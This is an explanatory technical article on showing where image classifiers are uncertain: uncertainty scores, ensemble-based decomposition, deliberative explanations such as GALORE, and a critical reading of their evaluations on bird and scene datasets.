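# Explanations that show where image classifiers are uncertain or insecure

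## What an ordinary heatmap leaves out, and how a classifier's doubt is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as bird species or lung diseases. Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training on labelled examples. Nobody can tell why a network gave an answer just by reading those numbers. The field of explainable AI tries to supply the reasons. For pictures, it usually does this with a heatmap, which colours each part of the image by how much it supported the answer.

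Unlike an ordinary heatmap, an explanation of uncertainty marks the parts of the image that lowered the classifier's confidence, names the competing classes, or shows what change would resolve the uncertainty or alter the result. *A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2023) gives the example of a doctor who receives the label "emphysema" and a heatmap, but may still want to know which parts of the scan could pass for fibrosis or healthy tissue. In this field, words like "doubt" and "insecure" are shorthand for facts about a network's output numbers, and don't refer to feelings or hacking.

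### From pixels to probabilities, and back to a map

A classifier passes the picture through a series of layers. In the convolutional networks that much of this literature uses, each layer is a grid of locations, and each location holds a list of numbers called activations. Each activation measures how strongly one learned pattern (an edge, a patch of red, something beak-like) appears at that location. The last grid is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in VGG16, an older network that explanation researchers still favour, and 7 by 7 in ResNet-50. A single cell therefore represents about half a percent of the picture in VGG16 and two percent in ResNet-50. A map made at that layer can't be much finer than this, even if it looks smooth on the screen.

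The final step turns the grid into one raw score per class. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive numbers $h_1(x), \dots, h_C(x)$ that add up to 1. The classifier predicts the class with the largest number.

A classifier's confidence values look like probabilities, and people treat them as such. A classifier is calibrated if its predictions made with a confidence of 0.76 are right 76 times in 100, but networks often fail this test without correction. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, recommend temperature scaling as a strong fix that takes very little computation. It divides all the raw scores by one constant, fitted on images held back from training, which changes the confidence but not the order of the classes.

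An attribution map runs the calculation in reverse. It gives each location a number for how much it contributed to a chosen output $p$, for instance the probability of "Cardinal". The simplest recipe is gradient times activation:

$$a_{i,j} = \sum_{d} \frac{\partial p}{\partial F_{i,j,d}} \, F_{i,j,d}$$

Here $F_{i,j,d}$ is the activation of pattern $d$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and the derivative is the rate at which $p$ changes with that activation. Suppose one cell on the bird's breast has an activation of 2 for "red plumage", with a gradient of 0.1, and an activation of 1 for "pale bill", with a gradient of −0.05. The cell's attribution is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. Grad-CAM, probably the best-known variant, first averages each pattern's gradient over the whole grid, giving the pattern the same weight everywhere. It then adds up the weighted activations in each cell and sets negative totals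 to zero. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over many steps along a straight line from a blank reference to the actual activations, then multiplies that average by the difference between the actual and reference activations.

The output $p$ can be a class probability or any other number that the network computes smoothly, including a measure of doubt. Practitioners usually rescale the finished map to run from 0 to 1, as Wang and Vasconcelos do. This removes information about the classifier's confidence, so a prediction at 0.35 and one at 0.99 both produce a bright red peak.

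### The cardinal at 0.76

Wang and Vasconcelos's running example is a photograph that a network labels "Cardinal" with probability 0.76. It comes from CUB200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species that is a standard test for fine-grained classification, where classes differ only in small details. The heatmap highlights the bird, which rules out the possibility that the network was relying on the branch. But it doesn't show which other classes received the remaining probability, nearly a quarter of the total, or why.

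Computing the map for the runner-up is of limited help. The two researchers report that on such pictures, Grad-CAM heatmaps cover most of the bird and vary little from one likely class to the next. The map for "Summer Tanager", another red bird, looks much like the map for "Cardinal". Neither map is wrong, because red plumage, wings and a tail support both labels. The researchers compare this to explaining why a picture shows a truck. An attribution method would list the wheels, hood, seats, lights and flatbed, but all of these except the flatbed would also be listed for a car.

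An ordinary heatmap is good enough for telling birds from dogs, but it fails for classes that an educated layperson would also confuse, which is where people most want help.

CUB200 is useful for studying this because its makers annotated each bird at 15 points, including the beak, crown, throat, wings and tail, and recorded attributes such as eye colour and belly pattern. If two species share a belly pattern, doubt about the belly would be reasonable, and a researcher can check whether a map of doubt highlights it. Wang and Vasconcelos also used ADE20K, which has more than 1,000 scene categories and outlines of 150 kinds of object within the scenes. This dataset is much harder. They had only about 16 examples per category, and their networks stayed below 60 percent accuracy.

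A second picture shows that the reasons for an answer can differ from the reasons for doubting it. In *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2025) gave a picture of a white wolf to a network that classified ten kinds of dog. The network labelled it a Samoyed, a fluffy white breed. Their explanation of the prediction pointed to a Samoyed's ears, face and legs, while their explanation of the uncertainty pointed to a wolf's head, fur and legs. The two explanations cover much the same parts of the animal, since a face is part of a head and the legs appear in both, but one identifies dog features and the other wolf features. This is one picture, chosen to illustrate a method, but it suggests that a display of doubt needs to show what the competing evidence is as well as where it is.

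### Turning doubt into a number

Mapping a classifier's doubt requires first defining it. An uncertainty score is one number per image for how unsure the model is. Some papers use the complement and call it a confidence or easiness score, so it helps to check whether a higher score means more or less uncertainty.

The cheapest score is one minus the largest probability:

$$u_{\max}(x) = 1 - \max_y h_y(x)$$

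For the cardinal it is 0.24. This ignores how the remaining probability is spread, which entropy takes into account. Entropy, $H(h) = -\sum_y h_y \log_2 h_y$, is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 C$, when all $C$ classes are equal. Dividing by that maximum gives a score between 0 and 1:

$$u_{H}(x) = -\frac{1}{\log_2 C}\sum_y h_y(x)\log_2 h_y(x)$$

The two scores can differ widely and even rank pictures in opposite orders. If the cardinal's missing 0.24 all goes to Summer Tanager, the entropy is 0.80 bits, or 0.10 after normalising for 200 classes. If the 0.24 is spread evenly over the other 199 species, the entropy is 2.63 bits, or 0.34 after normalising. One minus the largest probability is 0.24 in both cases. A picture with a probability of 0.5 for each of two species is more uncertain than the evenly spread case by one minus the largest probability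 (0.5 against 0.24), but less uncertain by normalised entropy (0.13 against 0.34). Normalised entropy over many classes is therefore less useful for finding pictures where two classes compete, because it tends to rank them low.

Both scores come from the classifier's own output, so they share its blind spots. Another approach is to train a second network to predict how hard each image is. In *Towards Realistic Predictors*, Wang and Vasconcelos (2018) argued that this network should be separate from the classifier but tuned to it, and should learn from the classifier's mistakes without labels marking images as easy or hard. Their second network outputs a hardness score $u_{hp}(x)$ between 0 and 1, and one minus this is the easiness score. They trained the two networks together adversarially, so that the hardness scores improve as the classifier does. When the system rejected images with high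 hardness scores, its accuracy on the rest was higher than that of an equivalent ordinary classifier.

The separate predictor seems to matter for explanations too. In the 2023 experiments, all three scores sharpened ordinary heatmaps, but for deliberative explanations, which list the regions where two classes compete, only the easiness score gave better results than using no score. Wang and Vasconcelos (2019), in *Deliberative Explanations*, had already reported the most accurate results with difficulty scores from outside the classifier. Under gradient times activation, the map of one minus the largest probability is the ordinary heatmap with its sign reversed, because the constant 1 has no gradient. It therefore adds no information, which may partly explain these results. Some caution is needed because the same two people designed the hardness predictor and the explanations it helped, and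 they tested deliberative explanations only on the 100 images with the highest difficulty scores in each dataset.

### Doubt from the image and doubt from the model

None of these scores distinguishes doubt that comes from the image or its labels from doubt that comes from too little relevant training data. The first kind is called aleatoric uncertainty, and more data would not remove it. For example, if a photograph shows a bird from behind with its head hidden, no amount of training would reveal the species. The second kind is called epistemic uncertainty. It arises, for example, when the photograph is fine but the network saw almost no birds in that plumage during training. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes the two kinds, for classification, as class overlap and lack of training support. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) similarly describes aleatoric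 uncertainty as high where many examples conflict and epistemic uncertainty as high where examples are few.

A single network's output doesn't directly separate the two kinds of doubt, because it is one list of probabilities and both kinds flatten it. The standard remedy is to train an ensemble of several networks, commonly five, from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. The networks should agree where the training data determined the answer, but they can extrapolate differently elsewhere.

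With $M$ members whose probability lists are $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and whose average is $\bar p$, the entropy of the average splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is the average doubt in the individual members' predictions. The epistemic part is the extra doubt that appears when those predictions are pooled, and it equals the mutual information.

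An ensemble with two members and two classes, Cardinal and Summer Tanager, shows how this works. If both members output (0.5, 0.5), each has an entropy of 1 bit, so the aleatoric part is 1 bit. Their average is also (0.5, 0.5), so the total is 1 bit and the epistemic part is 0. If one member instead outputs (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), each has an entropy of 0, so the aleatoric part is 0. The average is still (0.5, 0.5) and the total is still 1 bit, all of it epistemic. *JUCAL* (2026) draws the same contrast for larger ensembles, between one whose members all give intermediate probabilities and one split into equal groups that each confidently predict a different class. The averaged output alone doesn't distinguish these cases, though the sensible response to the first is a better photograph and to the second is more training examples.

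Real cases fall in between. If one member gives Cardinal 0.95 and the other gives it 0.57, the average is 0.76. The total uncertainty is 0.80 bits, of which 0.64 are aleatoric and 0.16 epistemic. If both members had given 0.76, the total would have been the same, but the epistemic part would have been zero.

Training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each step of training. The Monte Carlo variant leaves it on afterwards, runs the same image through the network many times and treats the runs as ensemble members. Roberts and colleagues estimated their uncertainties this way. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, the runs are so closely related that they disagree too little, particularly on images far from the training data.

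A deep ensemble outperformed a single network when Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared some two dozen methods on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, with ResNet-50 as the base. In one test, the system could refuse its most uncertain images and was scored by its accuracy on the rest, averaged over all rates of refusal. The single network reached 0.927, the ensemble 0.935 and Monte Carlo dropout 0.921. In another test, the uncertainty score had to separate ImageNet pictures from textures and wildlife photographs, both far from the training data. The result is the chance that a random unfamiliar picture scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing. The single network got 0.779, dropout 0.780 and the ensemble 0.820. On unfamiliar classes that closely resemble the known ones, the ensemble's lead was smaller, with 0.783 against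 0.777.

A single network is a reasonable place to start for flagging likely mistakes, and an ensemble is worth the extra computation mainly for images very different from the training data. The last comparison is discouraging for fine-grained classification, because a bird species missing from the training list is an unfamiliar class that resembles the known ones.

Measured uncertainty also depends on the formula. Hofman and colleagues show that one minus the largest probability, like entropy, splits into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The epistemic part is the average gap between each member's top probability and the probability it gives to the ensemble's choice. That gap is zero whenever all members rank the same class first. In the example above, with 0.95 and 0.57 for Cardinal, epistemic uncertainty is therefore zero, compared with 0.16 bits under the entropy formula. On the wildlife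 photographs, the switch lowered the ensemble's figure from 0.815 to 0.753. The formulas worked about equally well for deciding which images to refuse.

Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variation can count as either, depending on the class of model and the features it receives. They also report a known weakness of the mutual information term: it stays low when ensemble members spread their probability widely but in different ways, even though they disagree. The same image flaw can also contribute to both kinds of uncertainty. Blur is usually treated as a source of aleatoric uncertainty, but *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026), a study of brain scans, points out that poor image quality is also a departure from the training data, which can make ensemble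 members disagree. A high epistemic score is a good reason to check whether similar images are missing from the training set, but it doesn't prove that they are.

Even a perfect split would not show which classes are uncertain. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, object that one number cannot distinguish confusion between two harmless classes from confusion between a harmless and a dangerous one. They give each class $k$ its own share, $\mathrm{Var}[p_k]/(2\bar p_k)$, where the variance measures how much the members disagree about that class. The shares add up to roughly the epistemic total. In a test on retinal photographs, they used the shares of the serious disease grades to decide which images to pass to a human, which cut their measure of missed serious cases by 34.7 percent compared with using the single total. A doctor would then know which diagnoses are uncertain,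 but still not which part of the retina caused the uncertainty.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

An uncertain prediction is one with a high uncertainty score. Papers and product descriptions often don't distinguish uncertain predictions from three other problems, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

A prediction is fragile if a small change to the image can change the label. This depends on how the classifier would respond to slightly different pixels, so the probabilities for the original image are not enough to determine it. Adversarial attacks search for tiny perturbations that move an image from one class to another, and they can succeed on images that the network classified with near certainty. Conversely, a label with a probability of 0.3 is very uncertain when the remaining 0.7 is spread thinly over 199 other species, but it may be hard to flip because no single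 rival is close. Uncertainty and fragility overlap most when two classes are nearly tied, where the prediction is usually both uncertain and fragile.

An explanation is unreliable when the map itself is faulty, regardless of the prediction. Its colours may not reflect what the network computed, or may change a lot when the photograph shifts by a few pixels. One standard test replaces the trained network's settings with random ones. If the map hardly changes, it was not describing the trained network. Researchers also study the uncertainty of explanations, meaning how far to trust the map. That is a different subject from the maps discussed here, which concern how far to trust the label.

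The most dangerous of the four is the confident error, a wrong prediction with a low uncertainty score. A model that is 95 percent confident in the wrong class offers false assurance, as Gillis and Trappenberg put it, and the mistake may go unquestioned. Displaying uncertainty can't help directly, because the score is low. An ensemble catches such an error only if its members disagree. If they all learned the same mistake from the same data and each outputs (1, 0), the total entropy is zero, so there is no uncertainty to split into parts. Calibration reduces the problem on images like those used to fit it, but calibrated confidence can still be badly wrong when the images change, for example with a new camera or a new hospital.

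### Which display for which question

An uncertainty score is enough to pick out images whose classification is uncertain. Which display to use for one of those images depends on what the person examining it wants to know.

| The user's question | Kind of display | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Which region made the classifier unsure? | Uncertainty attribution | A heatmap computed for the uncertainty score instead of the predicted class |
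| Which classes was it torn between, and where? | Deliberative explanation | A list of insecurities, each a region with the pair of classes that compete over it |
| What would settle it? | Counterfactual explanation | What would have to change in the image for the output to change |
| What would flip it? | Fragility map | The regions where a small change is enough to change the label |

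## Marking the regions where two classes compete

The simplest way to show that a picture has several plausible labels is to draw one map per label. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, did this for a photograph that Google's Inception network had classified as electric guitar with probability 0.32, acoustic guitar with 0.24 and Labrador with 0.21. For each class, they kept the patches that supported it and greyed out the rest. The guitar was acoustic, and the maps suggested that the network chose "electric" because of the fretboard. But the viewer has to compare the maps by eye to find patches that support more than one class.

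Deliberative explanations, which Wang and Vasconcelos introduced in 2019, compute which regions of an image support two classes at once. Their main example is a photograph that a network labels Pelagic Cormorant, a black seabird. The explanation lists six of these regions, called insecurities. The first is the head, which resembles those of Brandt's Cormorant and the Common Raven. The fourth covers the legs and tail, where the competing classes are Common Raven and White-necked Raven. Only three of the six pairs include Pelagic Cormorant, but the others also bear on that label, because a tail that could belong to either of two ravens is a reason to doubt that the bird is a cormorant.

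### The procedure

The 2023 revision, which Wang and Vasconcelos call GALORE, is easier to implement. It needs a classifier with a grid of activations and some uncertainty score.

1. Take the five classes with the highest probabilities.
2. Compute an attribution map for each of them and one for the uncertainty score, and rescale all six maps to run from 0 to 1.
3. Form every pair of the five classes, which gives ten pairs.
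4. For each pair, multiply the two class maps and the uncertainty map, cell by cell.
5. Keep the cells whose product exceeds a threshold. They form the region.
6. Average the product over the region, and list the regions from the highest average to the lowest.

In symbols, let $m_{i,j}(p)$ be the attribution map for an output $p$, let $h_a$ and $h_b$ be the probabilities of the two classes, and let $u$ be the uncertainty score. The ambiguity map, the region and its strength are

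$$I_{i,j} = m_{i,j}(h_a)\, m_{i,j}(h_b)\, m_{i,j}(u), \qquad r = \{(i,j) : I_{i,j} > T\}, \qquad \rho(r) = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{(i,j)\in r} I_{i,j}$$

The procedure computes six attribution maps per image, and the multiplications add almost no computation. The display can also show sample photographs of the two competing classes next to each region, which helps a user who has never seen a White-necked Raven. The procedure runs on any dataset, and only the tests described below need annotated parts. One of the conference reviewers mistakenly listed the need for annotated training data as a limitation.

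The 2019 version ranked the five most likely classes separately at each grid location and kept the three with the largest attribution there. It formed a pair only if both classes were kept at the same location at least once. The revision ranks the classes once for the whole image and tries all ten pairs of the five most likely classes. Multiplying the maps then eliminates pairs that never overlap. The revision also added the formula for strength and an extension to three or more classes, which multiplies one map per class. In the published example, the candidates are two vireos, a warbler, a yellowthroat and a kingbird. The same framework produces counterfactual maps by combining the ingredients differently.

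### A four-cell example

Suppose the two classes are Cardinal and Summer Tanager, and the grid has only four cells. All the numbers are invented.

| Cell | Class a (Cardinal) | Class b (Summer Tanager) | Uncertainty | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red breast | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.648 |
| Crest | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Bill | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.072 |
| Branch | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The breast has by far the highest product because all three of its values are high. The branch has the same uncertainty value as the breast, but it supports neither bird, so its product is 72 times smaller. Adding the maps instead would give the branch 1.1 and the breast 2.6, making the branch much harder to exclude. Wang and Vasconcelos compare the product to the joint probability of independent events, but admit that the maps aren't really independent.

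The threshold determines both the region and its strength. At 0.5, the region is the breast alone, with a strength of 0.648. At 0.1, it also includes the crest, and the strength falls to (0.648 + 0.12) / 2 = 0.384. At 0.05, it also includes the bill, and the strength falls to 0.28. Lowering the threshold makes the region larger and weaker because each added cell has a smaller product than the cells already there.

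Changing the threshold can change the order of the list. Suppose a second pair of classes has products of 0.40, 0.38, 0.36 and 0.01 over the same four cells. At a threshold of 0.3, its region has three cells and a strength of 0.38, so it ranks below Cardinal and Summer Tanager at 0.648. At 0.05, its region and strength are unchanged, but the first pair drops to 0.28 and ranks second. Giving all regions the same area makes the comparison fairer, but the order can still change. The first pair leads when each region has one cell (0.648 against 0.40), and the second leads when each has two (0.39 against 0.384). Anyone who publishes a ranked list of insecurities should therefore state the area or threshold they used, and preferably check that the top entry stays first when either changes.

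The example also shows that the formula can't find conflicts between parts that support different classes. The crest is good evidence for Cardinal and the bill is good evidence for Summer Tanager. A birdwatcher would have good reason to hesitate, yet both cells get low products because neither supports both species. Similarly, in the photograph with the guitar, "electric guitar" and "acoustic guitar" compete over the same patches, but "Labrador" presumably draws its support from the dog, so the pair of guitar and Labrador would have no strong region. A reviewer of the 2019 paper made a similar point about its opening figure, a visual illusion that can look like a landscape or a face. The reviewer found the whole image ambiguous but not its individual regions. Deliberative explanations cover doubt about what a part is, but separate maps for each class still work better when the doubt comes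 from one part contradicting another.

Rescaling also hides how likely the two classes are. Probabilities determine which five classes are compared but don't affect the strengths after that. An image classified as a cardinal with probability 0.99 still has five top classes and ten pairs, so it could produce a list of seemingly strong insecurities even though the other four classes share at most 0.01 of the probability. It makes sense to compute the lists only for images with a high uncertainty score, and to print the class probabilities beside each region.

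### Building an answer key from shared parts

There is no ground truth for which regions made a network's output uncertain. As a substitute, Wang and Vasconcelos counted a part as ambiguous between two classes if it looks similar in both.

For the birds of CUB200 they started from the attributes recorded for each part, such as belly colour. Each species $c$ has a distribution $\phi^k_c$ over the possible values for part $k$. The similarity of two species with respect to that part is

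$$\alpha^k_{a,b} = e^{-\left[\mathrm{KL}(\phi^k_a \,\|\, \phi^k_b) + \mathrm{KL}(\phi^k_b \,\|\, \phi^k_a)\right]}$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly one distribution stands in for another, which is zero if they are identical. Say the belly is white in 90 percent of one species and yellow in the rest, and white in 80 percent of another. The similarity is 0.92. Against a species with a white belly in only 10 percent of cases, it is 0.03. The two researchers computed this for every part and every pair of species, and declared the top 20 percent of these combinations to be the true insecurities.

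The annotators marked each bird part with a single point, so the scoring counts points. Precision is the share of annotated points inside a region that are listed in the answer key as ambiguous for that pair of species. Recall is the share of the listed points that fall inside the region. If a region covers the belly, both legs and a wing, and the key lists the belly, both legs, the throat and the tail, precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/5.

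For the scenes of ADE20K, the "parts" are objects, and each object has only one attribute, its frequency in scenes of a given category. An object's ambiguity between two categories is the average of its two frequencies, if it appears in more than 30 percent of the scenes. The top 1 percent of combinations form the key. This average is higher for common objects, which indoors are mostly things like walls and floors, and doesn't really measure similarity. An object found in 90 percent of bedrooms and 40 percent of offices has an ambiguity of 0.65, more than one found in 60 percent of both. Because ADE20K has outlines of objects, the score is the area that the region and the object share, divided by the area they cover together.

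In both datasets, the key for a given pair of classes is the same for every photograph, even one where the belly is in deep shadow. It would also be the same for every network, because no network was used to make it.

### What the tests found

The tests used only the 100 most difficult images of each dataset. If each score was used to choose its own 100, the comparison between scores partly reflects differences between the images.

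The 2019 results for ADE20K are the most detailed. Each result is the overlap averaged over regions covering 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent of the picture. Unless a row is labeled otherwise, the network is VGG16, the maps use gradient times activation, and the uncertainty score comes from the separate hardness predictor.

| Variant | Average overlap (percent) | Spread over three runs |
|---|---|---|
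| Hardness predictor (standard version) | 23.80 | 0.19 |
| One minus the top probability | 21.79 | 0.03 |
| Entropy | 20.73 | 0.09 |
| No uncertainty map | 23.33 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 23.99 | 0.24 |
| Second-order maps | 24.26 | 0.30 |
| AlexNet | 22.55 | 0.65 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.60 | 0.22 |

The choice of uncertainty score matters most. The hardness predictor beats one minus the top probability by 2 points and entropy by 3, far more than the spread between runs. But leaving out the uncertainty map lowers the score by only 0.47 points, less than the 0.82 by which that variant's runs differ. The 2019 paper concludes that difficulty maps are important for deliberative explanations. The results on scenes support a weaker claim, that a bad uncertainty map hurts more than a good one helps.

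Using one minus the top probability as the uncertainty score can make the explanation worse, because its map is just the predicted class's heatmap reversed. After rescaling, a cell with 0.9 for the predicted class gets 0.1 for uncertainty. Suppose Cardinal is the prediction in the example above, and the four cells belong to a larger map that reaches both 0 and 1. The uncertainty values are then 0.1 for the breast, 0.2 for the crest, 0.8 for the bill and 0.9 for the branch, and the products are 0.072, 0.048, 0.144 and 0.009. The top region is now the bill, which mainly supports Summer Tanager, instead of the breast, which both species share. Practitioners without a hardness predictor are probably better off multiplying only the two class maps.

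The second-order maps are a refinement that the 2019 abstract credits with the most accurate explanations. Gradient times activation assumes that the output changes at a constant rate. The refinement adds a term for how the rate itself changes:

$$m_{i,j} = \nabla g_{i,j}^{\top} F_{i,j} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, F_{i,j}^{\top} H_{i,j} F_{i,j}$$

Here $F_{i,j}$ is the list of activations at a location, $\nabla g_{i,j}$ is the gradient of the output $g$ with respect to them, and $H_{i,j}$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The gain on ADE20K is 0.46 points, with spreads of 0.30 and 0.19. The paper finds no significant difference there but reports a clearer gain on the birds. A second reviewer called the improvement rather small. By 2023, Wang and Vasconcelos had left second-order maps out of the comparison. They tried integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, Score-CAM (which weights the activations without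 using gradients) and SHAP (which divides credit using a rule from game theory). All four did slightly better than plain gradient times activation, but none was consistently the best, so choosing an attribution method is not worth much of a practitioner's effort.

An overlap of 23.80 percent is hard to judge because the table has no row for random regions, but the overlap expected by chance can be estimated roughly. If an object fills 60 percent of a picture, a randomly placed region covering 10 percent of the picture will overlap it by about 0.06 / 0.64, or 9.4 percent, and one covering half the picture will overlap it by about 0.30 / 0.80, or 37.5 percent. The reported overlaps at those two region sizes are 8.63 and 38.29 percent. This doesn't show that the regions are random, because few objects are that large and chance would give less overlap for smaller ones. But large objects such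 as walls, floors and buildings dominate the key, and without their sizes it is hard to say how far above chance the method is.

On the birds, the 2019 paper does give a figure for chance. Random insecurities had a precision of about 20 percent, compared with 38 to 50 percent for VGG16's, depending on the score and the threshold. This gap may overstate the method's success, because the random baseline probably drew the species at random as well as the region. Its precision matches the share of all combinations that the key counts as ambiguous, which is also about 20 percent. Two species from the same network's top five are usually close relatives and share many parts, so even a random region would often fall on a shared part. A fairer baseline would keep the pair of species and randomise only the region.

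The shape of the curves raises the same doubt. If the strongest cells sat on shared parts, precision would start high and fall as the region grew to include the rest of the bird. Wang and Vasconcelos describe precision as fairly constant, and take this as a sign that the regions cover ambiguous areas but have imperfect outlines. A flat curve could also mean that the method is good at choosing which species compete but not very good at finding where. The 2023 paper has some evidence against this reading. Across regions, strength correlated strongly with precision, and crowd workers picked out the competing classes more often from these regions than from random crops of the same size.

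The revision includes a weak baseline for location. For each pair of classes, it takes one random training photograph of each, slides a window over the test image and looks for patches in the two photographs that can replace the window with the least change in the two probabilities. Such a window is supposed to contain something the classes share, but a window that doesn't affect the network's output, such as a piece of sky, also passes this test. The baseline did sometimes mark the background. GALORE did better on almost every measure and was much faster because it needs no search. It wasn't using its best settings, because the comparison used the top probability as its confidence score to keep the models the same size. However, the two researchers devised the baseline themselves, since they knew of no earlier method for deliberative explanations.

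Triples of classes gave higher precision than pairs at the same recall. The suggested explanation is that three similar birds share many attributes and that a third map reduces the risk of missing one. The answer key may also contribute, because a triple's similarity is that of its least similar pair. Triples therefore generally score lower, and the similarity cutoff for their top 20 percent is lower than for pairs. A part that narrowly missed counting as ambiguous for two species could count for three.

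### Do networks deliberate like people?

Both papers conclude that the network's deliberation correlates with human reasoning. Their examples are persuasive. In a photograph of a Glaucous Gull, one region covers the legs and belly, where California Gull competes with Herring Gull. All three species have buff legs and plain white bellies. Another region covers the bill and forehead, where Western Gull is the rival, and both species have a hooked bill and a white forehead. In a photograph of a Black Tern, the tail is ambiguous between Arctic and Elegant Terns, which both have forked tails. Among the scenes, a region of wall, floor, ceiling and window is ambiguous between a bedroom and a living room.

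However, the descriptions in these examples, such as "buff legs", come from the annotators. The first reviewer asked how Wang and Vasconcelos knew that black legs had caused the cormorant's fourth insecurity, rather than "two pointy sticks". The tests can't answer this, because they show only that a region contains a part that people would find ambiguous. The network may have responded to the colour of the legs, their outline or the gravel between them. Separating these possibilities would require changing one of these features in the photograph and recomputing the probabilities.

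A similar problem affects the comparison of networks. On the birds, ResNet-50's regions were much more precise than VGG16's, although the two classify about equally well, and both papers infer that ResNet-50 uses more human-like deliberations. But a better match to the key could mean either that a network reasons more like a person or that it is easier to explain. In ResNet-50, only an averaging step and one linear layer follow the last grid, so gradient times activation describes the raw class score exactly. VGG16 has several more layers after its last grid, so the same formula only approximates the score. The results on the scenes don't support the inference either. VGG16 scored 23.80 and ResNet-50 scored 22.60. The 2019 paper describes this as no clear difference, although the gap is more than five times either network's spread.

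The word "deliberation" is too strong for what these networks do. They compute all their probabilities in a single pass, without weighing one candidate, setting it aside and returning to it. The list of insecurities comes from multiplying maps afterwards, so it isn't a record of the network deliberating. It can still be a useful summary of where the evidence is compatible with several classes, and the regions did pass basic checks, such as staying mostly the same when the photograph moved by a few pixels.

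### Finding the competing classes from disagreement

GALORE picks the most probable classes as its candidates, which doesn't show whether two classes are exchanging probability or both just have high probabilities. An ensemble's predictions contain that information. Toure and Stephens calculate each class's share of epistemic uncertainty by dividing the variance of its probability by twice that probability's mean, and they also proposed a score for pairs of classes.

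Dividing by the mean makes the shares comparable. A probability that averages 0.01 can't have a variance above about 0.01, however much the ensemble members disagree, because it can't go below zero. Without the division, rare classes would always look settled. This mattered in the test on retinal photographs, where the most serious grade had an average probability of about 0.06. Using the raw variance of the serious grades to decide which images to hand to a person gave worse results than using plain entropy.

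Suppose ten members classify the cardinal. Five assign 0.95 to Cardinal and 0.05 to Summer Tanager, and the other five assign 0.57 and 0.43. The variance is 0.040 for both species because their probabilities sum to 1. The means are 0.76 and 0.24. Dividing each species' variance by twice its mean gives a share of 0.040 / 1.52 = 0.026 for Cardinal and 0.040 / 0.48 = 0.084 for Summer Tanager, which add up to 0.110 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), or 0.16 bits. The exact epistemic uncertainty is also 0.110 nats. The less likely class has the larger share because the same change in probability is larger relative to its mean.

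The pair score multiplies two shares, takes the square root, and then multiplies the result by the strength of the negative correlation between the two probabilities:

$$\sqrt{C_i\, C_j}\;\max(0, -\rho_{ij})$$

Here $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the shares and $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation across the members. If the two probabilities rise and fall together, the score is zero. For the two birds, the correlation is exactly −1, so the score is 0.047. Toure and Stephens sum this score over every pair of one harmless and one serious class.

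Which score works better depends on how the ensemble was produced. With a network trained from the start to represent its own uncertainty, the largest share among the serious grades did better, at 0.285 on the measure of missed serious cases (lower is better) against 0.416 for the pair score. The pair score did better with Monte Carlo dropout (0.197 against 0.419) and with an ensemble of five networks (0.223 against 0.390). Most practitioners have dropout or ensembles, so the pair score is probably the better default for them. The per-class shares are an approximation that gets worse for rare classes, and only 63 percent of images with the most serious grade passed a check on its accuracy.

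The shares can also distinguish errors with similar total uncertainty. The network labelled some of the most serious cases as healthy and others as one grade too mild. Average epistemic uncertainty was nearly the same in the two groups, at 0.024 and 0.027 nats. In the first group, it was concentrated on the intermediate grade that the network had skipped, while in the second, the healthy grade had a higher share.

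An obvious next step would be to choose the two classes with the pair score and then find the region with GALORE's multiplication, but neither paper tests this combination. The number of classes could be an obstacle. The retinal test had only four classes, and with 100 classes of everyday objects, the sum of the shares exceeded the exact total by 17 percent for one kind of network and 89 percent for another. Toure and Stephens say that tests on collections with many more classes remain to be done.

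### Letting two classes argue

Kori, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, turn the competition between the two most likely classes into a debate between two small networks. The proponent argues for the predicted class, and the opponent argues for the runner-up. Each argument is a visual feature, which the display shows as a region of the image.

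The method first learns a codebook for every class, a limited set of typical features, and trains a simplified classifier to reproduce the original's answers from those features alone. The two debaters then take turns putting forward one feature each. Each debater has its own estimate of how well the predicted class fits the features so far. It records the other side's feature as support if the feature raises that estimate and as an attack if the feature lowers it. The two may disagree about the same feature, which is why the exchanges are "free". The debate ends when both sides reach the same verdict or when new features add little to the earlier ones. Training rewards each debater for keeping its estimate in line with the side it argues.

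The result is a sequence of regions for each class, including regions that favour only one of the two. The method could therefore show the crest and the bill of the earlier example, which GALORE's product suppresses. But it considers only two classes, so it would have missed the ravens in the cormorant picture unless one of them had been the runner-up.

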